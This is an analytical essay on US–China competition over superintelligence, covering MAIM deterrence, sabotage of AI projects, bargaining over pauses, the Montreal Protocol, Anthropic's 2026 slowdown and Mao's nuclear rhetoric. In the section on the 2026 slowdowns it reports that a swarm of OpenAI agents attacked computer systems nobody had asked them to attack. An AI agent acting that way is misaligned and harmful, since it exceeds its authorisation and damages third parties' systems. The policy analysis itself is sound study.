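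Better cyber defences would remove the middle row of the table. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack and become dangerously unstable. In the example, the state at 15% would lose the only serious threat it could make, and the state at 30% would be left with its most dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival did so anyway and refused to negotiate, they would take that as confirmation that it was belligerent. But a government that saw no danger in its project might harden it to protect model weights from thieves, and might not understand why anyone objected.

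### Could sabotage stop a project?

The critics also disagree with MAIM's defenders about $r$. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats an argument he first made with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, also of RAND, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis thinks most attacks would only cause delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and return to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread across different organisations and types of machine, and an operator who spots an attack can turn off the power.

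Hendrycks and Khoja point to the exposure of large data centres and to security at most laboratories, which they call remarkably lax. They also think that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer in a race would rather put into progress.

Both sides could be right, since a delay of months or years is serious in a close race. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets American development back by at least six months. But the value of a delay to a state depends on what it fears. If China fears domination, six months may be enough to catch up. If it fears loss of control, the delay helps only if somebody uses it to make the technology safer, and an unworried rival would probably spend it on repairs. A worried state would therefore need to repeat the attack or use the delay to get an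 agreement.

### Would the unworried side give way?

The main argument for relying on threats when persuasion has failed is that they can deter even a government that doesn't believe in the risk of losing control of AI. If that government expects sabotage, such as a cyberattack, to ruin an expensive project, it has a reason not to start.

That reason may not be strong enough. Suppose an unworried government thinks superintelligence would be worth 100 to it and that a project would cost 10. Suppose also that its rival is certain to attack the project, with a 50% chance of success. Going ahead is still worth $0.5\times100-10=40$, compared with nothing for giving up. To deter this government through the risk of failure alone, its rival would need sabotage that worked more than 90% of the time. An attack that worked half the time would deter it only by also doing more than 40 units of other damage.

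Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make a similar point in words, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts development or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well carry on and hope that no attack succeeds. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion by considering how much the state stands to gain. The threat of mere delay seems too weak to deter a state that hopes for world dominance. To make the threat stronger, the deterring state would have to resort to punishment, at the top of the escalation ladder.

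Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. Other states could tie their threats to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, which would give the rival a reason to choose slower ones. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least learn how determined it was. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that any state would actually continue under these pressures.

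The reply seems strongest for small demands. An unworried government could accept a slower method without giving up superintelligence or conceding that the fast method was dangerous. Persuading it to abandon superintelligence altogether is much harder, and Abecassis's objection still applies to that. Risk aversion may help somewhat, since Abecassis allows that leaders might refuse a gamble with a high chance of losing a huge investment, even if its expected value were positive.

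Leaders can also be unworried about losing control for different reasons. The government in the example thinks superintelligence is close and that its engineers can handle it, which makes it about as hard to deter as a government can be. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would give up less by stopping. If it valued the project at only 15, going ahead would be worth −2.5 and it would back down. Convincing it that superintelligence was possible, without also convincing it of the danger, would make it harder to deter.

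### Bluff, or a bid for supremacy

A government that receives a threat has to judge whether the sender means it. An unworried government might do this by putting its own estimate of $p$ into the rule. If that estimate is 1%, a cyberattack would prevent 5.5 units of harm but cause 10, so the threat looks like a bluff. But the sender believes $p$ is 15%, so it will attack. Deterrence fails here even though the threat was sincere and the unworried government could have been deterred. To recognize that the threat was real, it needed to know its rival's estimate of $p$, but it didn't have to agree with it.

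Delaney argues that Washington might wrongly conclude that China was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, recommends escalating gradually. A covert operation or a limited cyberattack would show that the state making the threat was serious before anyone fired a missile. I think these early steps are weak evidence of fear, though, because in the table even the unworried state gains from covert sabotage.

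The unworried government may also believe the threat but not the reason given for it. Sabotage meant to stop a runaway AI would also bring the saboteur closer to the lead. Leaders who think the runaway AI is imaginary will look for another motive, and competitive advantage is an obvious one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the threats are self-defence rather than aggression, because the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively.

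That answer works if both governments agree about what the project is. If one of them regards it as ordinary technological progress, it won't think its rival has anything to defend itself against. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the world currently treats training an AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as security experts come to understand the stakes, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But by 1950 nobody doubted that atomic bombs worked, whereas expert opinion about loss of control may not converge in the same way before governments have to decide.

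A state worried about losing control of AI would look less like it was seeking supremacy if it also stopped its own project. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, but that sabotaging American AI while still racing would likely provoke escalation.

### What theories of war add

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether differing beliefs can cause wars. The puzzle is that war destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville, and gives Strongland an 80% chance of winning a war between them. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever won. Strongland expects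 70 from fighting and Weakville expects 10, so both would prefer any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 to war.

Now suppose Weakville believes it has an even chance of winning. It then expects 40 from war, while Strongland still expects 70. Because both sides are optimistic about war, no peaceful division of the 100 can satisfy them both.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, accepts that such disagreements occur but asks why rational leaders would not resolve them by sharing what they know. He argues that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. His other main explanation for war is the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a settlement to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. For example, a declining state may attack because a rising one can't credibly promise restraint once it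 is strong.

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam went further in a 2004 model in which two nations start with different beliefs about who would win (what economists call noncommon priors), rather than different information. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected that this departure from convention was unnecessary, and Smith and Stam (2006) defended it. The case against mutual optimism as a cause of war is that if my enemy is also willing to fight, it may know something I don't, so I should become less confident and look for a settlement. This reasoning has little force if I think my enemy has the same evidence and is simply wrong.

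Disagreement about loss of control often looks like the latter sort. Both governments can read the same experiments, and neither has seen a superintelligence. An unworried leadership needn't conclude from its rival's alarm that the danger is real, but it can learn something about the rival's resolve, and that can be enough to keep the peace. Strongland and Weakville may each welcome a fight because they disagree about who would win. Two AI powers, by contrast, can agree entirely about what an attack would do and disagree only about how much it would benefit the attacker, so the unworried state has no reason to welcome one.

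But a government's resolve is private, as Fearon would expect. A government that put $p$ at 5% would not find a cyberattack worthwhile in the original example, because it could prevent only 7.5 units of harm. It would still like its rival to think that it put $p$ at 15%, since making a frightening threat would do it less harm than carrying out an attack. The rival knows this, so it discounts every expression of alarm, including the honest ones.

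The commitment problem may be worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* considers it the more important of Fearon's two mechanisms in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Since a victor with superintelligence would be hard to hold to its word, Delaney raises the possibility of writing into the AI's specifications that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard. This would address only the risk that the victor dominates other states. If the worried state doubts its rival's competence, even a sincere promise to keep the AI under control would not reassure it. It would need a promise not to build the AI at all, and a way to verify that the promise was being kept.

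### Seeing the project, and seeing it as a threat

A rival's progress in AI is difficult to check, for reasons Jason Ross Arnold sets out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more, and it doesn't show up in satellite photographs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and may be spread over a dozen laboratories with several sites each. Spying also raises tensions, because a government can use what it learns about a rival's progress to speed up its own.

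Arnold fears two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might not notice a new model architecture until too late. If each side thinks the other is about to attack on suspicion alone, each has a reason to attack first.

The more worried a state is, the more likely it is to attack over a false alarm. A state unsure whether a project is really a bid for superintelligence would multiply the left-hand side of the sabotage rule by its confidence that the project is one. With the original numbers, a state that puts $p$ at 15% attacks only if it is more than 80% confident. A state that puts $p$ at 40% attacks if it is more than 40% confident, so it might well hit a harmless project and start a war by mistake. An unworried government might provoke that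 war without realizing that its cloud-computing service looked alarming.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague red lines can deter attacks. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying exactly what would trigger it, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

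The comparison is less reassuring when the two sides disagree about the danger. Everyone understands why a country would be furious about losing its electricity, but an unworried government can't guess where a vague line on AI lies if it doesn't see why there should be one. It would need to be told in some detail, and Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuing talks for this purpose. They also want inspections. Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to use the threat to obtain the inspections. Abecassis suggests either threatening something other than the suspect AI project or drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see those more easily, and a worried state can more readily explain why it objects to a chip factory or data centre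 than why it objects to an algorithm. But an earlier line forbids more, including projects that an unworried government values for ordinary reasons.

None of this matters unless at least one government thinks superintelligence is a threat. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a shared understanding of the situation helped make nuclear deterrence work, and that MAIM lacks one. Delaney, writing alone, estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China will act effectively and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives the overall figure of about 25%. One reason to doubt the first step is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr also sees little sign that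 either government thinks in MAIM's terms, and Abecassis asks why there have been no threats or sabotage yet, apart from export controls.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and cyber commands need little reason to prepare attacks on its data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. Many American security analysts already understand the argument, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that their Chinese counterparts do too. This is a fair point about preparation, but political leaders decide whether to attack, and they may not share their analysts' views.

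### Restraint without threats

Mazarr's most serious charge is that MAIM would make war more likely. Neither side could tell when its rival's project had become dangerous, so each would watch the other with near paranoia, in what the RAND critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also prevent the strike, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

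Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep up in AI, gather better intelligence and make its society and infrastructure more resilient. The proposal relies on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one country gains an absolute advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose deterring conflict through resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

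In the sabotage rule, resilience lowers $L$, because a country that can withstand a rival's lead has less to fear from it. It also lowers $r$, because dispersed and hardened projects are harder to sabotage. Both changes make attacking less tempting, and resilience could well be safer than MAIM for two governments that fear only each other. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, and expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to cause panic.

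Mazarr's proposal has another drawback for a government that fears losing control. Resilience would help the government cope with smaller accidents, which Mazarr expects to be the more common danger, but it offers little protection against an AI that nobody can stop. The government would also have promised not to use its only means of stopping an unworried rival, and if it changed its mind, the rival's data centres would be harder to disable.

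## Can the less worried side take advantage of the more worried one?

The less worried side can take advantage of the more worried one, most easily when the worried government is so afraid of losing control that it would hold back whatever its rival did. An unworried rival that knew this could overtake it or demand concessions in return for cooperating. A rival that secretly shared the fear could deny it to win larger concessions. A worried government can protect itself by making its restraint conditional and by making others worse off if they stay out of an agreement. The ozone negotiations of the 1980s show that this can work for chemicals. It is harder to do for AI, and the training delay that Anthropic announced in 2026 was probably too small to test whether anyone would exploit it.

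### Overtaking a rival that pauses

In the extended version of Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause by one of two equal rivals raises the other's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. To take advantage of this, the unworried state needs to know that the pause is real, how long it will last, and whether that is long enough to catch up. A laboratory that stops releasing models may still be improving them in private. A rival that mistakes this for a pause could spend heavily and still be behind.

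The size of the lead also limits this strategy. Suppose the worried state is nine months ahead, meaning its rival would need nine months at its present pace to reach the leader's current level. The rival would catch up in nine months if the leader stopped completely, or in 18 months if the leader continued at half the rival's pace. Catching up could take longer if the rival has been learning from the leader's products, because a leader that pauses gives it less to copy.

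A rival may also lack the means to speed up. Tencent said in November 2026 that its next AI model would be late and that development would slow. An analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) attributed this to American chip controls. As the rival closes the gap, the worried state also has more reason to sabotage the rival's project.

### Charging for restraint

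The unworried state could instead offer to pause in return for something such as money, technology or a political concession. To decide how much to ask for, it needs to know how much its rival fears losing control and what the rival would do if the talks failed.

The payoffs from the extended model show why the second of these matters so much. One state sets $C$, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, at 1, and an equal rival sets it at 10. The worried state will pause whatever the other does. The unworried state gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing too, so it needs a payment of at least 0.07 to join the pause. If it joined, the worried state's payoff would rise from −1.04 to 0.50, so the worried state should be willing to pay up to 1.54. If both states value a safe victory equally, the unworried one could demand more than 20 times what it loses by pausing.

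Suppose the worried state could convince its rival that it would race if the rival did. The unworried state would then have to choose between a joint pause, worth 0.50 to it, and a joint race, worth 0.28. It should agree to pause without asking for anything in return, provided it expects to be caught if it cheats. Carrying out the threat to race would lower the worried state's payoff by only about 0.03, by its own estimate, because pausing alone barely reduces the danger. A moderately worried state, with a $C$ of 5, could convince its rival more easily because it really would race. A state is in the weakest bargaining position when it is extremely worried and others know it.

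Other things limit how much the less worried side can charge. A worried government won't pay much more for restraint than it thinks sabotage would cost, so demanding too much could provoke an attack. It will also be reluctant to pay in advanced chips, or anything else that would help its rival race if the deal collapsed. And it has to worry about repeated demands, since a state that gets paid to stop one dangerous project has a reason to start another.

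### Hiding one's own fear

A worried government could pretend not to be worried to get paid for a pause it wanted anyway. Suppose its $C$ is 2. If its rival pauses, it gets 0.50 by pausing too and 0.45 by racing, so it would pause without payment. But if it can pass for a state with a $C$ of 1, it can ask for compensation.

The bluffing state risks having to race to keep up the act. If its rival pauses anyway, the bluff lowers its payoff by only 0.05. If the rival races too, the bluffing state's payoff falls to about 0.13. A state with a $C$ of 5 would do far worse, getting 0.08 if its rival pauses and −0.33 if its rival races. Bluffing is therefore most tempting to governments that are only slightly worried.

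A government that pretends to be less worried than it is needs to know that its rival would rather make concessions than race or attack. It also has to keep its own scientists and regulators from contradicting it, because it can't easily tell other countries that runaway AI is a fantasy while writing rules against it at home. If two worried governments both bluffed this way, they could end up in a race that neither wanted.

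A state that threatens sabotage has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate its fear, so its rival has grounds to doubt both alarm and unconcern.

### How the worried side can protect itself

One defence is for the worried state to pause only while it is ahead and resume before its rival catches up. It can then lose no more than its lead, provided it can measure that lead. This does not help a state that is already behind. It also ends the pause just as the rival is about to reach the dangerous capabilities, when a worried government would most want a pause.

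A government can also pause only for as long as its rival does. It would have to be able to detect cheating and restart quickly, so it would keep its engineers and computers ready. One side also has to pause first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing, and would look for ways to slow China down.

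Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would reverse the order and get an agreement first. He supports a pause only if it is global and verifiable and includes China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Waiting for an agreement avoids giving up part of a lead with no guarantee that the other side will respond, but neither side slows down in the meantime.

The remaining defences change the rival's payoffs. The worried side can pay for restraint, preferably in instalments that stop if the rival cheats, or it can penalize states that stay out of a pause. In the example, any penalty worth more than 0.07 would persuade the unworried state to join. But the penalty has to end when the state joins, or it may weaken the rival without giving it any reason to cooperate.

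### The ozone talks

The ozone negotiations tested most of these defences. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The European Community, which was less convinced, cut CFC use in sprays by 30% and capped its production capacity, which was well above its actual output.

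In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes something close to overtaking. After the American ban on CFC sprays, the European Community became the world's largest producer of CFCs and exported about a third of its output. At Vienna in 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on production. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the Community wanted a worldwide cap on production capacity, so each side was proposing roughly what it had already done.

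When talks resumed in December 1986, Washington wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, while the Community wanted little more than a cap. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and were using an environmental scare to sell them. Washington's bargaining position was also weakened by the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring Americans benefits worth dozens of times the cost. A doubtful rival could reasonably have expected the United States to make cuts whether or not others joined.

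In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for freezing CFC consumption at its 1986 level and then halving it by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The doubters could accept limits without sharing Washington's view of the danger.

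The treaty's limits would take effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Article 4 penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from them, and later of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members also agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. But they could exempt an outsider that proved it was obeying the same limits.

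Benedick thought the trade measures were important, and they gave exporters reason to worry, since exporters stood to lose a customer each time another country joined. Bills in the US Congress would also have restricted imports from countries without similar controls. But West Germany was pressing the rest of the Community to accept cuts, and public concern was growing, so the trade threats don't fully explain why the Community agreed. The Community also won much smaller cuts than Washington had wanted and the right to meet its consumption limits as a single unit.

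Other countries held out for more before joining. China and India used few CFCs but planned to expand refrigeration greatly, and they stayed out at first, although the treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990, the members set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. It would have $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This shows that a country can get better terms by holding out, though it would be unfair to call it simple exploitation, since rich countries had caused most of the damage.

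CFCs were much easier to restrain than AI would be. A handful of chemical companies made most of them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. In 1986, DuPont announced that it would support international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A refrigerator works much the same with a different coolant, but nobody knows of a harmless substitute for superintelligence that would give a government the same power.

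Trade in CFCs was also visible, because they crossed borders in cylinders and appliances. Even secret production shows up in the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. A country that cheated also couldn't use extra CFCs to dominate the world, so the countries that cut back could wait for the others without that risk.

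### The slowdowns of 2026

Amodei made the case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He pointed out that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, none of which meant halting training altogether. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its competitors did. Then companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

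Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would adopt similar steps. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also agreed publicly the same day. Their agreement mattered because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slowed down alone would probably lose its place to an American competitor before a Chinese one caught up.

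The essay proposed slowing down only while ahead of China. Amodei warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the prediction that these projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". This is the belief behind the saviour premium. Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI models would become military dominance, and that a large American lead might provoke China to attack.

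The American lead may be too short for this approach. Amodei hoped that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. But he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A slowdown no longer than that lead could add a year at most, and only by using all of it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

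Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while Anthropic improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial in such a close race. A complete halt of six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead.

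But Anthropic didn't halt its other research. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. If that is about right, the delay gives China almost no advantage and the world almost no extra time. The better security could even protect Anthropic's lead by making it harder for a rival to steal a model's weights instead of catching up on its own.

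Waiting periods would have a larger effect. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates how much each wait would delay two milestones, assuming it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
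|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the lower row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Under those assumptions, a lead of 6 to 12 months would cover the longer wait, but only barely at 6 months. A Chinese developer that ignored the rule could then be close behind.

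Amodei's *Part 2* calls stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But it also promises that Anthropic would stop if the company came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, apparently whatever China did. The most worried state in the model behaves the same way, and a rival that believed the promise would have little reason to offer anything in return.

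Chinese officials and researchers mostly treated the September essay, which also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, as an attempt to hold China back. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of wanting to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. There was suspicion outside China too. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. Europeans had similar suspicions about DuPont in 1986.

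Eric Xu gave the clearest answer from a Chinese company. He was then the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes both AI models and the chips they run on. According to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), Xu said that Chinese developers should speed up until they could see the risks for themselves, and that they might then feel as the American companies did. He also wanted to balance progress with managing risk. A developer that followed this advice would use an American slowdown to catch up, even if it didn't intend to exploit anyone. Xu may have been sincere, or he may have been thinking of chip sales. His remarks don't show that any Chinese company sped up because the Americans had slowed down.

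Attitudes had softened little by December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But Gao also favoured restricting systems that could rewrite their own goals, and other speakers wanted to implement a US–China arrangement for reporting AI incidents. Narrow measures like these might attract support that a general slowdown would not. Altman said that slower internal development had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

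Amodei's plan differs from the Montreal Protocol in how it treats countries that stay out. Under his plan, Washington would seek China's cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls make it harder for China to overtake America if America slows down, but China would apparently face them whether or not it showed restraint, so they give it no reason to join. Washington could offer to relax them in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was holding back, but China would keep the chips it had already received if the agreement broke down.

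## What happened when Mao dismissed the danger of nuclear war?

Mao Zedong, who led China from 1949 until 1976, said for years that nuclear weapons would not decide wars and that humanity would recover even if half of it died. The United States and later the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, but neither did. China tested its first bomb in 1964, promised never to use one first and kept its arsenal small. Anyone who relied on Mao's words would have misjudged what he would do, though he probably believed much of what he said.

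### What Mao said, and who wrote it down

In August 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and Mao's Communists were fighting a civil war. The American journalist Anna Louise Strong asked Mao what would happen if the Americans used the bomb. He replied that it was a "paper tiger", which looked terrible but wasn't. In the official text, *Talk with the American Correspondent Anna Louise Strong* (1946), he also calls it "a weapon of mass slaughter" and says that the people, not one or two new weapons, decide wars. He called Hitler and the tsar paper tigers too, so the phrase meant that an enemy would lose in the end, not that it was harmless. Party editors prepared this text for Mao's selected works, so its gist is more certain than its exact wording.

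Mao argued the point at length with Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, on 23 October 1954. This is his best-documented statement because both sides took notes. The Chinese version is the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong's Second Meeting with Nehru* (1954). Mao told Nehru that atomic bombs differed from guns, as guns had from swords, only in killing more people. He expected a third world war to kill hundreds of millions.

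Nehru disagreed. He said a nuclear war would destroy the administrative, military and industrial centres of both sides within weeks, and perhaps leave no government able to make peace. Mao conceded that the new weapons differed in quality and said he had been talking only about who wins wars. But he didn't accept that governments would disappear, arguing that survivors would always set up new ones. *Minutes of Talks with Mao Tse-tung, Beijing, 23 October 1954* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1954), the Indian version, closely matches the Chinese one on all of this.

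Mao also told Nehru that China needed decades of peace and that a war would wreck its Five-Year Plan. Yet he argued that the two world wars had brought communists to power and freed colonies, and that a third would push most of the world into revolution. Nehru pointed out that, by this reasoning, war was bad and people should avoid it, but they might welcome it if it came. Mao ended by saying that China and India should work together to prevent war.

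Three months later, during a crisis over islands in the Taiwan Strait, Mao told Finland's first ambassador to China that the Chinese would not give in to American "atomic blackmail". He said that even if American bombs blew up the whole earth, it would hardly matter to the universe, though it might be "a major event for the solar system". He also said that China did not want war but would hit back if anyone invaded. This account comes from Mao's *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb* (1955), which gives only the "main points" of the conversation and appeared in a volume of his works issued after his death.

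Mao made his most notorious remarks on 18 November 1957, at a conference of communist parties in Moscow. The Soviet Union had just launched the first satellites, and he wanted to persuade the delegates that the West had fallen behind for good. Two versions of the speech survive. Mao's *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957) comes from a Russian archive and reached English through two translations. Mao's *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957) is the text as he later edited it.

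| | Russian archive's record | Mao's edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a nuclear war | A third of humanity is too low a guess, and half "would not be that bad" | A third of humanity, or perhaps half |
| Comment on those deaths | "very scary" | None |
| Whom Mao had debated | Nehru | "a foreign statesman" |
| What China wants | Fifteen years of peace, though it is ready to stop construction if war comes | Fifteen years of peace, though it will fight if it has no alternative |

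In the Russian archive's record, Mao says that losing half of humanity would not be so bad because the imperialists would have forced the war on the communists. When he edited the speech, he removed the most damaging phrase but kept the argument that the survivors would live in a socialist world and the population would recover.

Mao said in Moscow that he had made this argument to Nehru, including the point about half of humanity. Neither record of their talk on 23 October contains that exchange. He may have been recalling another conversation they had that month, or embellishing the story for a new audience.

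The evidence for an even harsher remark is hearsay. UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) reported that Mao "is said to have" asked a Yugoslav visitor in 1957 why it would matter if atomic bombs killed 300 million Chinese, when many would still be left. UPI added that he had never said such a thing publicly.

These remarks became part of the public quarrel between China and the Soviet Union in 1963. In an open letter that July, the Soviet party accused Chinese leaders of being ready to sacrifice hundreds of millions of people, and pointed out that an atomic bomb kills workers as well as capitalists. In September, Beijing published a version of the Moscow passage and accused the Soviets of twisting it. By then Moscow had signed a treaty with Washington and London to limit nuclear tests, which Beijing bitterly opposed. Neither side's account is good evidence of what Mao thought, because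 Soviet writers had a motive to make him look like a maniac and Chinese writers had a motive to make him look misunderstood. The Nehru minutes and the Russian archive's record of the speech are better evidence because they were not written for publication.

### What China did

Mao called the atomic bomb a paper tiger, but in the same month as his conversation with the Finnish ambassador, he decided that China would build one, despite the expense for a poor country. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, attribute this partly to the crisis over the islands. Mao knew that China couldn't neutralize American nuclear strength, but he thought that even a few weapons would raise its prestige. A second crisis in 1958, and American nuclear deployments on Taiwan, convinced him that he had been right to build the bomb.

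China exploded its first atomic device on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) presented the test as a response to American "nuclear blackmail". In the excerpt reproduced by Fordham University, China promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time or under any circumstances". According to a book extract in ThePrint, Premier Zhou Enlai supervised the drafting and sent the text to Mao and other leaders for approval two days before the test.

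The promise was easy to make, since China would have lost any nuclear exchange it started. The size of its arsenal is stronger evidence of restraint. By later estimates, China had about 50 warheads in 1969, when the Soviet Union had more than 10,000, and China still had only a few hundred half a century later. Poverty and technical difficulty explain why it started slowly, but not why it kept its arsenal small for decades afterward.

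Mao did take some military risks. He sent an army to fight the Americans in Korea in 1950, when they had the bomb and China didn't. He also shelled islands held by Taiwan, an American ally, in both crises. From 1964, he had whole industries moved deep into the interior in case of war. He may have done this because he feared an attack, because he thought China could survive one if it prepared, or quite possibly for both reasons.

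### Washington considers a strike

One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb might be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president believed a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson used declassified documents to show that Kennedy's officials then did much more than talk about the prospect, although Bundy later claimed otherwise.

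American specialists considered Soviet leaders more responsible than Chinese ones about the danger of nuclear escalation, so Kennedy hoped to recruit Moscow. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by troops from Taiwan, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic", because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. The Chiefs thought action with Soviet approval was more promising.

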